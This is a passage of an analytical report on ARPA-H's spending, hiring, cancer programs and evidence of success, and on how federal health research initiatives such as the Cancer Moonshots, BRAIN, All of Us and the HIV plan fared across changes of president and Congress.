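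*ARPA-H Should Zero In on Pandemic Prevention*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued for a narrower mission because Congress had provided less money than supporters had hoped. Focusing on pandemics would also have given ARPA-H something closer to a single customer, since the government buys vaccines in an emergency. But it would have meant less attention to cancer and the other diseases that had led people to support the agency.

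ARPA-H has no single customer for its products, so it looked for users and investors early. It assigned one of its three offices to test products with the people who would use them and another to help teams bring their ideas to market. This is sensible but may not be enough. ARPA-E also has no single customer, and its start-ups did not clearly do better in business than similar companies.

Several of NIH's advisers worried about the difficulty of biology. Roberta Diaz Brinton, a brain researcher who had worked on Defense Department projects, doubted that DARPA's strict deadlines would suit medicine as well as they sometimes suit engineering. Shelley Berger of the University of Pennsylvania could not imagine a timetable for finding out how the arrangement of DNA in a cell affects what the cell does. Lander replied that ordinary grants should still fund most such research, and that ARPA-H should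 take it on only if it needed unusual scale or coordination.

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, nobody had the technology to finish it, but everyone knew the goal was to read the 3 billion letters of human DNA. The project drove the technology forward, and the cost of reading a genome eventually fell from $3 billion to about $500. A manager can set milestones for a project with such a clear goal even when the method is uncertain. Setting milestones for an Alzheimer's cure is much harder because scientists still disagree about what causes the disease.

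A technology that works can still fail because of how people behave. Lander wanted ARPA-H to fund social as well as molecular projects, including an effort to end racial disparities in maternal deaths and premature births. A prototype can't prove that such an effort succeeds, because the result depends on whether women can get care and how hospitals treat them. Sekar and Gallo noted that the law's goals emphasize biomedical science and technology, whereas ARPA-H's first list of focus areas also covered prevention and the health system. One complaint about the 1971 approach was that it neglected the delivery of care. Congress left ARPA-H free to work on this but gave it less encouragement to do so.

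Regulation was an early concern too. When Wright and Ling were promoting HARPA in 2017, David Walt of Harvard, who had chaired an advisory council for DARPA, told Axios that improving health care "isn't the same as implementing a new device in the military". A new drug needs FDA approval, and then insurers have to agree to pay for it. The law addresses the first step by letting the FDA meet with ARPA-H about its most important projects, at ARPA-H's expense.

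Congress did less about payment. The House bill would have made ARPA-H share information with the agency that runs Medicare, to help it decide what to cover. The final law doesn't require this. It also doesn't guarantee that agency a seat on ARPA-H's advisory committee, although the ARPA-H director can invite it to join.

Patients may also be unable to afford what ARPA-H helps to invent. Sampat and Cook-Deegan warned that other transactions can omit the government's usual rights over patents from federally funded research, which allow it to intervene if a company does not make its product available on reasonable terms. NIH has never used those rights, so the loss may be small in practice, but ARPA-H's law sets no condition on prices in their place.

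Francis Cuss, a former chief scientist at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, tested the idea by asking Lander about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, a problem whose obstacles include regulation and weak sales as well as science. Lander thought the problem was too big for one project but said ARPA-H could fund parts of it, such as a way to make resistant bacteria vulnerable to old drugs again. Cuss liked the answer but reminded him that somebody would still have to buy the new antibiotics. Doctors try to save such drugs for emergencies, so a program could meet all its milestones and still leave a company with a product it can't afford to keep making.

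## What ARPA-H has done with its money and people

ARPA-H missed both of the numerical performance targets it set itself for fiscal 2025. According to its budget request for 2027, it had 27 program managers, compared with a target of 50, and had committed 6.9 percent of its fiscal 2025 money by the end of that year, compared with a target of 60 percent.

### Slow spending and too few managers

ARPA-H committed about $104 million of a $1.5 billion appropriation in its first year. It could still use the rest, because Congress gives the agency several years to commit each appropriation. For 2025, ARPA-H lists $1.17 billion of expenses by category. If that is what it committed during the year, about nine-tenths of that money came from earlier appropriations, and the agency was funding a lot of research but was a year or more behind in committing its appropriations.

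When ARPA-H is slow to spend its money, research starts later and the large unspent balance makes a budget cut easier to defend. The White House requested $945 million for the agency in both 2026 and 2027, but Congress provided $1.5 billion for 2026, three times the $500 million that the agency's law authorizes.

The shortage of managers probably explains part of the delay, because each ARPA-H program begins with a manager's idea. DARPA had about $30 million a year for each manager in 2018, whereas ARPA-H's 27 managers had $56 million each. ARPA-H would need 50 managers to match DARPA's ratio.

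ARPA-H can afford to hire more of them. Staff whose pay the director sets individually earned an average of about $262,000 in 2025. Twenty more people at that salary would cost about $5 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of the budget.

Hiring has improved. ARPA-H had 15 program managers in July 2024 and about 30 in January 2026, when its new director, Alicia Jackson, hoped to add up to 20 more, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director eyes future beyond vaccines, 'winning the biotech race' against China*. But the budget request includes the equivalent of 132 full-time staff in both 2026 and 2027, slightly fewer than in 2025. Unless that plan changes, new managers will have to replace other employees.

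ARPA-H's other performance measures also track activity rather than results. One is the time between approving a program and notifying Congress, which was 39 days in 2025. Another counted the programs and projects that used the offices that help teams find users and investors. ARPA-H is dropping that measure, although finding buyers is one of the hardest parts of applying the ARPA model to medicine.

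### What the auditors found

By July 2024, ARPA-H had 118 employees, 66 of them in scientific jobs, according to *Biomedical Research* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. ARPA-H officials said they had hired administrators and senior managers first, which helps explain why the agency had few program managers two years after its founding.

GAO mainly criticized ARPA-H for having no process for planning its workforce. Officials said that private companies paid more and that few people had the right skills, especially among the underrepresented groups that the law directs ARPA-H to recruit. The agency had offered extra pay to attract scientists and visited colleges to recruit, but it had not analyzed its data on the offers or checked whether the visits worked.

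Planning matters more at ARPA-H than at most agencies because its managers can stay for no more than six years. To keep 50 managers on three-year terms, it would have to hire about 17 a year. If every manager stayed all six years, it would still need to hire about eight. In the 18 months to January 2026, the number of managers rose by only about 15, before many first terms had ended.

GAO recommended that ARPA-H plan its workforce, check whether its recruiting works, and study its use of extra pay. ARPA-H agreed with all three recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open in September 2026, 21 months after the report.

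ARPA-H responded faster to a GAO audit of duplicate research funding. The audit report, published in February 2024 and also titled *Biomedical Research*, examined how ARPA-H, NIH and two other health agencies avoid paying for the same research. It found that agency staff check databases, ask applicants about other funding, and consult one another. Because scientists need to repeat some studies to confirm important results, the auditors objected only to duplication that serves no such purpose.

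Congress had created a committee of eight federal agencies to help ARPA-H coordinate its work, but the committee's draft charter did not explain how members would share information. GAO recommended finishing the charter, and the members agreed on a final version by September 2024, which closed the recommendation. The closure is weak evidence about whether ARPA-H's projects duplicate NIH's, because GAO reviewed the agencies' procedures and did not compare the projects one by one.

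### Surgery that shows where a tumor ends

ARPA-H invested more than $400 million in cancer in its first two years, according to The ASCO Post. One of its earliest cancer programs, Precision Surgical Interventions (PSI), is meant to solve a common problem in surgery.

A surgeon often can't see where a tumor ends and healthy tissue begins. After the operation, a pathologist examines the edge of the removed tissue, called the margin, under a microscope, and the result usually takes days. Cancer cells at the margin suggest that some of the tumor is still in the patient, who may then need a second operation. Hospitals can freeze a slice of tissue and check it during surgery, but this takes at least 20 minutes per slice, and freezing can distort the tissue.

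PSI's goal is a device that gives the surgeon an answer within 15 minutes, without a pathologist in the room. Teams can design it to scan either the removed tissue or the cavity left in the body. The program also funds devices that show nerves, blood vessels and other structures up to one centimeter below the surface, so surgeons can avoid cutting them.

ARPA-H chose eight teams in August 2024 and committed up to $150 million. It had already published milestones for a two-year phase and a three-year phase. The table lists some of the milestones for devices that scan removed tissue, taken from ARPA-H's *Precision Surgical Interventions (PSI)* (2023).

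| Requirement | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen size | 4 cm on each side | 10 cm on each side |
| Finest detail | 10 micrometers | 0.5 micrometers |
| Time | Up to 60 minutes for ten slices | 5 minutes to prepare and 10 to scan |
| Analysis | Working prototype | Software finds the cancer and shows its location |

By the end, the software must find at least 98 percent of the margins that contain cancer (its sensitivity) and clear at least 95 percent of those that don't (its specificity). Surgeons using the device should leave unnoticed cancer at the margin in fewer than 2 percent of operations. ARPA-H can use these milestones to decide whether to keep funding a team.

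This is how the ARPA model is supposed to work. The milestones are measurable, and the second phase is much harder than the first. But the main test of accuracy is rather small. ARPA-H asks each team to test its device on tissue from 150 operations for each of two cancers. If 30 of those 150 specimens have cancer at the margin, a device that misses one of them scores 96.7 percent and fails. Even a good device, with a true sensitivity of 98 percent, would by chance miss at least one and fail 45 percent of the time (1 − 0.98^30). A worse device, with a true sensitivity of 90 percent, would have about a 4 percent chance of finding all 30.

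Elsewhere in the same document, ARPA-H asks for only 100 specimens, which would make the result even less reliable. Teams could reduce the problem by scoring many areas of each specimen separately.

One team, at the University of Illinois, has up to $33 million to build a device called MarginDx. It scans the cavity quickly with one kind of light-based imaging, then examines suspicious areas in finer detail with another, and neither step requires a dye. After a year the team had a working prototype on a laboratory bench but had not yet fitted the parts onto a single cart (Melton, 2025, *Delivering a MarginDx Prototype in One Year*). ARPA-H staff visited in September 2025 and tried it. The team's leader, Stephen Boppart, said the project felt more like a start-up than a university laboratory.

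That is good progress for one year, but it is an engineering result. Boppart's team still had to pass an outside review at the end of the second year and show that the device works in surgery. Even then, ARPA-H would need to know whether the device reduces second operations. Under the 2023 call, teams that scan removed tissue must record this, along with cost and the length of surgery, but it is a secondary measure.

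### Trials that change with the tumor

Many cancers that have spread respond to a drug at first and then become resistant to it. Doctors often discover this only when a scan shows that the tumor has grown. ARPA-H's ADAPT program aims to detect resistance earlier and change the treatment before the cancer gets worse. The agency has committed up to $142 million to the program, according to the MIT Jameel Clinic, whose researchers are developing some of its software.

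ADAPT relies on biomarkers that doctors measure repeatedly during treatment. *The ADAPT learning cancer treatment system* (Bild, Sangar and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds, including the "delta biomarker", a change in the tumor about three weeks after a patient starts a drug. Researchers compare blood tests, scans and sometimes tissue samples from before and after the first weeks of treatment. If the changes suggest that the drug is unlikely to work, the doctor can add a second drug or switch to another.

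Other software will try to predict how a tumor will evolve and which sequence of drugs would control it longest. A doctor needs to understand a recommendation before acting on it, so Bild and colleagues want models that link their predictions to known biology. The models must also work when some of a patient's test results are missing.

ADAPT has three trials, each for a different cancer:

| Trial | Patients | What the trial adjusts |
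|---|---|---|
| EVOLVE | Metastatic breast cancer, mostly after hormone therapy has stopped working | The order and combination of later treatments |
| ASCEND-CRC | Metastatic colorectal cancer | Whether to continue, strengthen or switch treatment after early changes |
| IMMUNO-BIOMAP | Advanced lung cancer, starting with immunotherapy | Which new drug to try if the cancer progresses |

The colorectal trial shows how the approach could work. In the first phase, researchers check whether early changes in the tumor predict how patients do. In the second, they test new drugs in smaller groups of patients whose tumors share a biomarker. As results come in, researchers assign more patients to the treatments that seem to work better. They will also replace some new control patients with "synthetic" controls, which are typically built from earlier patients' records.

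This design could save time, because a single trial can test many drugs and biomarkers. But a biomarker that correctly predicts a drug will fail may not help patients if the next drug fails too. To find out whether adapting treatment helps, researchers would need to act on the biomarker for some randomly chosen patients and give the others standard care. Comparisons with old records are less reliable, because the earlier patients may have been sicker or received worse care.

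ADAPT's breast and lung trials opened in February 2026. ARPA-H calls the ADAPT trials its first interventional trials, meaning trials that assign a treatment to patients. Each is expected to enroll more than 500 people and follow changes in their tumors over six years. Some biomarker findings may come sooner, but full results are unlikely before 2032.

ADAPT also shows how close a program manager can be to the people receiving the money. Its manager, Andrea Bild, wrote the 2026 commentary with scientists from participating organizations, including MIT and the MD Anderson cancer center. ARPA-H tells managers not to write papers with researchers they fund, though it may not apply the rule to a description of a program. The commentary also lists Bild as affiliated with City of Hope, the California cancer center where the lung trial opened. These ties are not evidence of favoritism, and a manager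 needs to know the field, but they show why outside review of awards, which the law does not require, could be useful.

### Early detection and radiotherapy

ARPA-H has reported less progress on early detection. It tells Congress that its programs are advancing new ways to detect cancer, but its list of accomplishments for 2027 includes no results from this work. Research!America reports that in March 2026 the agency launched Delphi, a program to develop small, cheap sensors that track hormones, drug levels and signs of immune activity. The sensors are meant to detect many diseases earlier, including cancer.

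A detection program can meet all its technical milestones without saving lives, because a sensitive test may find harmless growths. Sensor accuracy is a sensible early milestone, but a fall in deaths or late-stage cancer would be a better final one.

1-CURE, a much bolder program that also began in March 2026, aims to develop a single low-cost form of radiotherapy that would treat local, metastatic and treatment-resistant cancers in days instead of months. Radiotherapy normally works only where doctors aim it, but irradiating one tumor occasionally shrinks others elsewhere in the body, probably because it stimulates the immune system. This is called the abscopal effect.

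1-CURE tries to make that rare effect reliable by combining very fast, high-dose radiation with materials that strengthen the response, according to BIDMC's *New ARPA-H Research Programs and Initiatives* (2026). The project fits the ARPA model well because the effect is real but nobody can produce it on demand. The budget request calls it radiotherapy "effective against all cancers", which repeats the kind of promise that damaged the war on cancer in the 1970s.

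### SURPASS and faster clinical trials

On September 30, 2026, HHS (2026) announced SURPASS, a five-year ARPA-H program to redesign clinical trials for cancer and other diseases. It is the agency's broadest attempt to speed up cancer treatment. Developing a drug can take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion, and more than 90 percent of candidates fail.

Companies usually test a drug in three separate phases, first checking its safety in a small group, then looking for signs of benefit in a larger one, and finally comparing it with existing treatment in an even larger one. Between phases they stop to analyze results, plan the next trial and recruit patients. SURPASS will fund teams that replace the separate phases with one continuous trial, analyze data as it arrives, and automate routine work. Each team must include a company or other organization with a drug to test, according to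 Owens (2026) in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*.

The program's manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens that the savings were hard to quantify but that there was no reason not to aim for a tenfold cut in the cost of clinical development. She also hoped to cut the time by half or more. These goals are not milestones, and they are less precise than PSI's requirements. ARPA-H was still inviting proposals in October (Jensen, 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*), so SURPASS has no results yet.

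Continuous analysis can also make a useless drug more likely to appear to work. With the common statistical test, the chance of this is 5 percent if researchers check the results once. If they check five times and stop at the first success, it rises to about 14 percent. Statisticians can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but they have to set the rules before the trial begins.

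Five days after the launch, Doctors for America, a physicians' advocacy group, raised a different objection in *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), warning that smaller trials, or trials that replace some patients with computer simulations, could miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case, while a trial that gives it to 300 has a 26 percent chance.

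The group also complained that HHS had not disclosed the program's funding or explained how it would check the simulations. Fedyukina said the Food and Drug Administration had taken part in the planning and would face no surprises. That should prevent a team from finishing a trial that regulators then refuse to accept, but it leaves open how much evidence from a simulation is enough. One solution would be to run the new design alongside an ordinary trial of the same drug and compare the results.

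ARPA-H also announced three smaller projects alongside SURPASS. One will use AI to help hospitals run their first clinical trials, which could matter a great deal for cancer because so few patients join trials. The other two concern shared data and help for patients with complex cancers. The trial-site project may be the easiest to judge, because ARPA-H can count the sites that open and the patients who join.

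### How strong are the claimed successes?

The budget request describes five early successes at length. The table grades each by the strongest evidence that ARPA-H gives for it.

| Program | Goal | Best result claimed | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEA | Restore sight with transplanted eyes | Regrowth of a severed optic nerve | Laboratory or animal result |
| NITRO | Repair joints by injection | Regrowth of cartilage after one injection | Laboratory or animal result |
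| HEART | Print a working heart in under an hour | Structure of a full-sized heart in four hours | Prototype |
| MATRIX | Find new uses for existing drugs | Recovery of one very ill patient | Single patient |
| DIGIHEALS | Protect hospitals from cyberattacks | Flaws found in a patient monitor already in use | Practical finding, plus a prototype |

None of the five results comes from a large clinical trial, and none is an approved treatment. ADAPT's trials, the agency's first to assign treatments to patients, opened only in 2026.

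In the eye program, teams removed human donor eyes, transported them and kept them viable. They also grew nerve cells past the point where the two optic nerves cross on their way to the brain. A transplanted eye is useless unless it connects to the brain. ARPA-H calls these results a strong foundation for restoring sight, but it reports no patient or animal that could see with a transplanted eye. It also doesn't say in which species the nerve cells grew.

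ARPA-H also does not say whether its joint-repair results came from animals or people. It reports that a single injection regrew cartilage in joints with moderate disease and that another treatment regrew bone and reduced pain. Regrowing cartilage in an animal would be promising, but an arthritis treatment also has to be safe and relieve pain in people for years.

The printed heart is easier to assess because its goal included a printing time of one hour. Its makers took four hours, and they reproduced the heart's shape and network of blood vessels but did not make an organ that beats. Speed may be the easier part to improve. Getting several types of human cell to survive and work together in a full-sized heart is a much larger step.

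MATRIX uses software to look for new uses for existing drugs. It has scored about 3,000 drugs against 22,000 diseases, or about 66 million pairs. ARPA-H credits it with helping to find a drug combination for a man with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, after every other treatment had failed. He recovered enough to walk out of intensive care.

His recovery is a real benefit, and strong evidence that he needed the right drugs. But one case can't show how often the software is right. If only one pair in a thousand looked promising, doctors would still have about 66,000 to consider. MATRIX could test its predictions by choosing a few hundred in advance and recording every success and failure.

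DIGIHEALS has the most immediate practical result, because it addressed a danger to equipment already in use and didn't need a clinical trial to be valuable. Its researchers helped find security flaws in the Contec CMS8000, a monitor that hospitals in several countries use to track patients' vital signs. They then tested the manufacturer's fixes and found that some had introduced new flaws.

The program also built a system for recovering from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment. In a test, six to eight trained people used it to bring a 20-bed emergency department back online in 34 minutes. The test did not show whether an ordinary hospital, with many more beds and less preparation, could do the same during a real attack. ARPA-H planned larger demonstrations for 2026.

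These five examples are also limited as evidence because ARPA-H selected them to persuade Congress to fund it, and it has launched more than two dozen programs. A fair assessment would cover all of them, including the milestones each has missed as well as those it has met.

### Does ARPA-H stop weak projects?

Jackson told Congress that when projects miss their milestones, "we end them quickly" and move the money to better ones. The budget request contains no example. A convincing example would include the milestone, the team's result, the money saved and the project that received it. Projects that end because a new administration dislikes their subject are not evidence of whether managers can recognize scientific failure.

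Many of these decisions are only now due. PSI's first phase lasts two years, so the eight teams that ARPA-H chose in August 2024 should have reached its end in the second half of 2026. If all eight continue, ARPA-H may have chosen unusually well, or its milestones may have been too easy to meet or waive. If the agency stops several, it will have shown that it can act on failure, but it will take longer to learn whether it stopped the right ones.

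Four years is long enough to judge how ARPA-H hires, spends and designs programs, but not its effect on health. RNA vaccines reached the public nine years after DARPA invested in them, even though an emergency sped up the last steps. ARPA-H launched most of its programs after 2022, and many will run until the end of the decade.

ARPA-H has until the end of 2027 to seek an agreement for the National Academies' evaluation, but the 2027 budget request doesn't mention any preparations. The evaluation will be easier if ARPA-H keeps records of every milestone now, including any that managers change. PSI would be a good program for the evaluators to start with, because ARPA-H published the program's requirements a year before it chose the teams.

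## How health research initiatives survive a change of president

ADAPT's cancer trials should run until about 2032, so the president who takes office in January 2029 will inherit them. ARPA-H has already gone through one change of president, when Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025. Trump also inherited the first Moonshot from Obama in his first term.

A research initiative can lose its name, budget, staff or research aims and keep the others. Officials can keep a program's popular name after stripping its budget and staff, or continue the same research under a new name.

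### The first Moonshot under Trump

Trump took office in January 2017, about five weeks after Obama signed the 21st Century Cures Act. Biden's White House task force ended with Obama's term, but the research continued at NCI under the Moonshot name. Congress provided the money the Act had scheduled, and Trump signed the spending laws. In 2017 he chose Ned Sharpless to run NCI, and Sharpless held the job when Biden relaunched the Moonshot in 2022.

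The work outside NCI was harder to continue. The Blue Ribbon Panel had left obstacles such as insurance coverage to the task force, and after January 2017 no White House group was working on them. In 2017 Biden and his wife, Jill, founded a charity, the Biden Cancer Initiative, to keep companies, hospitals and patient groups working together. The charity depended on the Bidens to bring people together. They left its board in spring 2019, and it suspended operations that July, during Biden's presidential campaign.

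The Moonshot's scheduled funding ended in September 2023, even though Biden was president and the campaign had its own White House coordinator, because the president could not extend it without Congress. NCI's budget was $7.32 billion in 2023, including the last of the Moonshot money, and $7.35 billion in 2026 without any. NCI could therefore keep paying for projects such as the tumor atlases, but they now had to compete with its other research for a budget that was worth less after inflation.

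### The second Moonshot since January 2025

Biden ran the second Moonshot from the White House, through a coordinator and the Cancer Cabinet. Neither had its own authorizing law or research budget, and both ended with his presidency. Researchers can still measure progress toward halving the cancer death rate, but no White House office is now pursuing that goal.

Cancer research itself has fared better. For 2027 the White House asked Congress to cut NIH by 11 percent and its infectious disease institute by 28 percent, but to keep NCI at its 2026 level, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). A House committee proposed an extra $110 million for NCI.

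Funding for prevention is less secure. NCI's researchers had recommended more work on viral hepatitis to reduce liver cancer. CDC pays for this work from a budget line that also covers HIV, other sexually transmitted infections and tuberculosis. The White House proposed cutting that line from $1.38 billion to $300 million, and the House committee proposed $566 million. The White House also requested no money for NIH's institute on minority health, although the second Moonshot's leaders considered unequal access to care a main obstacle to their goal. The House committee rejected that proposal.

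Congress may reject the other cuts too. But these requests suggest that a president can drop a predecessor's campaign and still support laboratory research on the same disease, while the public health work the campaign needed loses funding.

### What presidents asked for ARPA-H and what Congress gave

The table compares the president's request for ARPA-H with the House's proposal and the final appropriation. The figures up to 2026 come from ARPA-H's 2027 budget request, and the figure for the House's 2027 proposal comes from COSSA.

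| Fiscal year | President making the request | Requested | House proposal | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Biden | $6.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2023 | Biden | $5.0 billion | $2.75 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | Biden | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2025 | Biden | $1.5 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | Trump | $945 million | $945 million | $1.5 billion |
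| 2027 | Trump | $945 million | $1.5 billion | Not settled by early December 2026 |

Congress gave ARPA-H much less than Biden requested in its first three years and much more than Trump requested for 2026. After the first year, the requests ranged from $945 million to $5 billion, but the appropriation stayed at $1.5 billion. The change of president therefore had little visible effect on the money Congress provided, though four years at the same amount is a cut after inflation.

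Control of the House affected proposals for ARPA-H's budget more than the change of president did. Under Democrats, the House proposed $3 billion and then $2.75 billion. Republicans took over in January 2023, and the next two House proposals were for $500 million, the amount that ARPA-H's law authorizes. The Senate proposed $1.5 billion in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and that amount became the final budget each time.

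For 2026, the House first accepted Trump's figure but then passed a final bill with $1.5 billion, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Trump signed it on February 3, 2026.

The House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 bill in June that would give ARPA-H $1.5 billion to commit by the end of September 2029, according to the bill's text (U.S. Congress). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 16. The Senate's bills keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. ARPA-H looks likely to receive $1.5 billion again, since the House committee proposed that amount. The two chambers still have to agree, and the government is running on temporary funding that expires on December 11.

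An appropriation helps research only if the agency commits the money. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying or redirecting money, or failing to spend it. ARPA-H spent slowly in 2025, possibly in part because it lacked a permanent director for more than half the year, but its shortage of program managers began under Biden.

### A new director and new priorities at ARPA-H

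The Trump administration dismissed Renee Wegrzyn, ARPA-H's first director, in February 2025, and Alicia Jackson took over in October.

Less senior staff also lost their jobs, despite ARPA-H's full budget. The agency laid off at least 15 employees in the same week that Trump signed its $1.5 billion appropriation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*. That equals about one in nine of the full-time positions in its 2026 budget.

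The number of program managers, who matter most under the ARPA model, roughly doubled between July 2024 and January 2026, but the totals don't show how many of the managers hired under Biden stayed. Because managers serve short terms, a president can replace most of them within four years just by choosing who fills the vacancies.

ARPA-H now organizes its research around five areas that it links to the administration's "Make America Healthy Again" agenda. Four roughly match the areas it used under Biden.

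| Area in the 2027 request | Closest area under Biden | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic disease | None | ADVOCATE, an AI system for heart patients |
| American manufacturing and rural access | Scalable Solutions | PARADIGM, mobile medical centers |
| Healthy well-being | Proactive Health | PROSPR, ways to measure aging |
| Security, efficiency and transparency | Resilient Systems | UPGRADE, protection against hospital cyberattacks |
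| Frontier health technologies | Health Science Futures | THEA, whole-eye transplants |

Some of the change is in how programs are labeled. The request lists ADVOCATE under manufacturing as well as chronic disease, although the program makes software that gives medical advice. All five successes the request describes to Congress, from eye transplants to hospital cybersecurity, began under Biden.

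Other changes are more substantial. ARPA-H plans work on viral illnesses that lead to chronic disease and on replacing or rejuvenating organs. It also presents faster clinical trials as an advantage in a biotechnology race with China. It no longer asks its standard questions about access and misuse.

According to the request, program managers design programs that "align with administration priorities". Managers still propose the programs, but this gives them a reason to favor ideas the White House will like. Biden also had priorities for ARPA-H, cancer above all, so political influence on its aims predates 2025. The exemption from NIH's peer review doesn't help a manager whose director wants different research.

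Canceled programs would be the clearest sign that ARPA-H's aims had changed, provided political decisions could be separated from scientific ones. If the agency's annual reports to Congress showed that most of the canceled projects had met their milestones, then poor results probably weren't the reason for canceling them.

### The BRAIN Initiative and All of Us

In 2013, Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, an effort to develop better tools for studying the brain. NIH pays for it partly from the ordinary budgets of ten institutes and centers and partly from money that the Cures Act scheduled for 2017 to 2026. The table combines figures from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* with those for 2026 from SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

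| Fiscal year | Cures Act money | Ordinary NIH money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $152 million | $468 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $450 million | $230 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $172 million | $230 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $91 million | $230 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $195 million | $234 million | $429 million |

In 2023 the scheduled funding rose by $298 million, and Congress used the increase to offset a $238 million cut in regular funding. The next year the scheduled funding fell back, Congress did not reverse its cut, and the total dropped by 41 percent. This happened while Biden was still president, and the schedule set in 2016 and the 2023 cut together did more damage than any change of president.

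The Cures Act provided $1.06 billion for BRAIN from 2022 to 2026 on an uneven schedule, and a jump in the payments made it easier for Congress to cut the initiative's regular funding. Equal payments of $212 million a year would have provided the same total without the jump.

The Cures money has run out. If Congress keeps only the ordinary $234 million, BRAIN will have 45 percent less in 2027 than in 2026. In spring 2026, 150 organizations asked Congress for $468 million instead, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

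Researchers also worry that NIH now pays for some multiyear grants in full at the start, which means an initiative can keep its budget and still support fewer new projects. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year, for example, takes $2.5 million from the first year's budget instead of $500,000, so NIH can start only a fifth as many such grants with the same money.

All of Us, which also grew out of an Obama initiative, aims to collect health data from at least a million Americans for research. It too received Cures money, through the Precision Medicine Initiative. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress kept most of NIH at its 2024 funding level for 2025 but cut the Cures account for brain research and precision medicine by $280 million, to the amount the Act had scheduled. BRAIN lost $81 million of that, so precision medicine must have lost the other $199 million. Without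 the schedule, both programs might have kept their 2024 funding, like most of NIH.

All of Us survived under its own name through Trump's first term and Biden's presidency. But a study that follows people for many years is particularly vulnerable to a sudden funding cut, because researchers can't later collect the measurements they missed.

### The 2019 plan to end the HIV epidemic

Trump announced the Ending the HIV Epidemic initiative in 2019. It aimed to cut new infections by 75 percent in five years and 90 percent in ten. The plan was to concentrate testing, treatment and preventive drugs in the places with the most infections or a heavy burden of HIV in rural areas. Unlike BRAIN, the initiative had no funding scheduled years ahead.

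Biden continued the initiative. According to a headline in the HIV+Hepatitis Policy Institute's *Ryan White Program*, one of his budgets proposed more money for domestic HIV work. The same page describes a House proposal that would have nearly eliminated the initiative.

In 2025 House Republicans tried again to end the plan, even though Trump, its founder, was back in office. The attempt was part of proposed HIV cuts of at least $1.7 billion, well beyond Trump's own request, according to the HIV+Hepatitis Policy Institute's *House Republicans Go Way Beyond President's Budget by Ending all HIV Prevention* (2025). Congress rejected those cuts in the final spending law for 2026, according to ContagionLive's *Congress Preserves Domestic HIV Funding in Final FY2026 Spending Deal* (2026).

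The dispute has resumed over the fiscal 2027 budget. Trump's request would cut some domestic HIV programs, according to KFF's *Domestic HIV Funding in the White House FY2027 Budget Request*. The House bill would end CDC's HIV prevention programs and the part of the initiative that pays for care (HIVMA, *House FY 2027 Labor-HHS bill continues assault on HIV programs*).

However, House bills are a poor guide to what becomes law. COSSA notes that the House also proposed abolishing the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in 2016, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The agency still received $345 million in 2026, and the House committee has now proposed abolishing it again.

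### What protects an initiative?

People who want a research program to last usually recommend establishing it by law, scheduling its funding years ahead, winning support in both parties, spreading its benefits across many congressional districts, and keeping it at some distance from any one politician. The records of the six initiatives support some of this advice better than the rest.

| Initiative | Launched under | Legal or financial protection | Later record |
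|---|---|---|---|
| First Moonshot | Obama | Money scheduled for seven years | Paid in full |
| BRAIN | Obama | Money scheduled for ten years | Sharp cuts from 2024 |
| All of Us | Obama | Money scheduled for ten years | Lost most of its scheduled money in 2025 |
| HIV plan | Trump | Annual appropriations only | Continued despite House bills to end it |
| Second Moonshot | Biden | None of its own | White House work ended in 2025 |
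| ARPA-H | Biden | Its own law | Money steady, director dismissed |

A law helps an organization survive. The Cancer Cabinet disappeared when its members left office, whereas Trump would need Congress's help to abolish ARPA-H. But a law does little to protect an organization's staff. The National Center for Education Statistics, a federal office outside medicine, received $121.5 million for 2026, yet COSSA reports that layoffs under Trump have removed most of its employees. Congress can also keep an initiative going without a dedicated law if enough members support funding it each year, as it has done with the HIV plan for seven years.

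Scheduled funding worked for the first Moonshot, the clearest success among the six. Congress paid every installment under two presidents from different parties. The law that set this schedule also scheduled steep funding drops for BRAIN and All of Us, and Congress deepened BRAIN's by also cutting its regular funding. A schedule seems to protect an initiative only while the installments last and Congress leaves the rest of its budget alone.

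Support in both parties probably matters, especially in the Senate. The Senate appropriations committee approved the 2026 health bill by 26 votes to 3 and rejected a 40 percent cut to NIH (Axios, 2025). O'Toole and Prest report in *AAMC, NIH Coalition Issue Statements on House FY27 HHS Spending Bill* that the House committee passed its 2027 bill 34 to 28 on party lines. That bill still included full funding for ARPA-H. Because these bills cover hundreds of programs, a vote on one is weak evidence of how members regard any single program.

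BRAIN is evidence that support in both parties is not enough to protect a program's budget. A Republican and two Democrats circulated a letter asking for more BRAIN funding, according to the American Brain Coalition's *Ask Your Legislator to Sign the House BRAIN Initiative Dear Colleague Letter*, but by then the budget had fallen by more than half from its peak. For ARPA-H, a group of organizations asked Congress for at least $1.5 billion for 2026, in a letter published by AAMC, the medical schools' association. Congress provided that amount, but it had also provided $1.5 billion in each of the previous three years.

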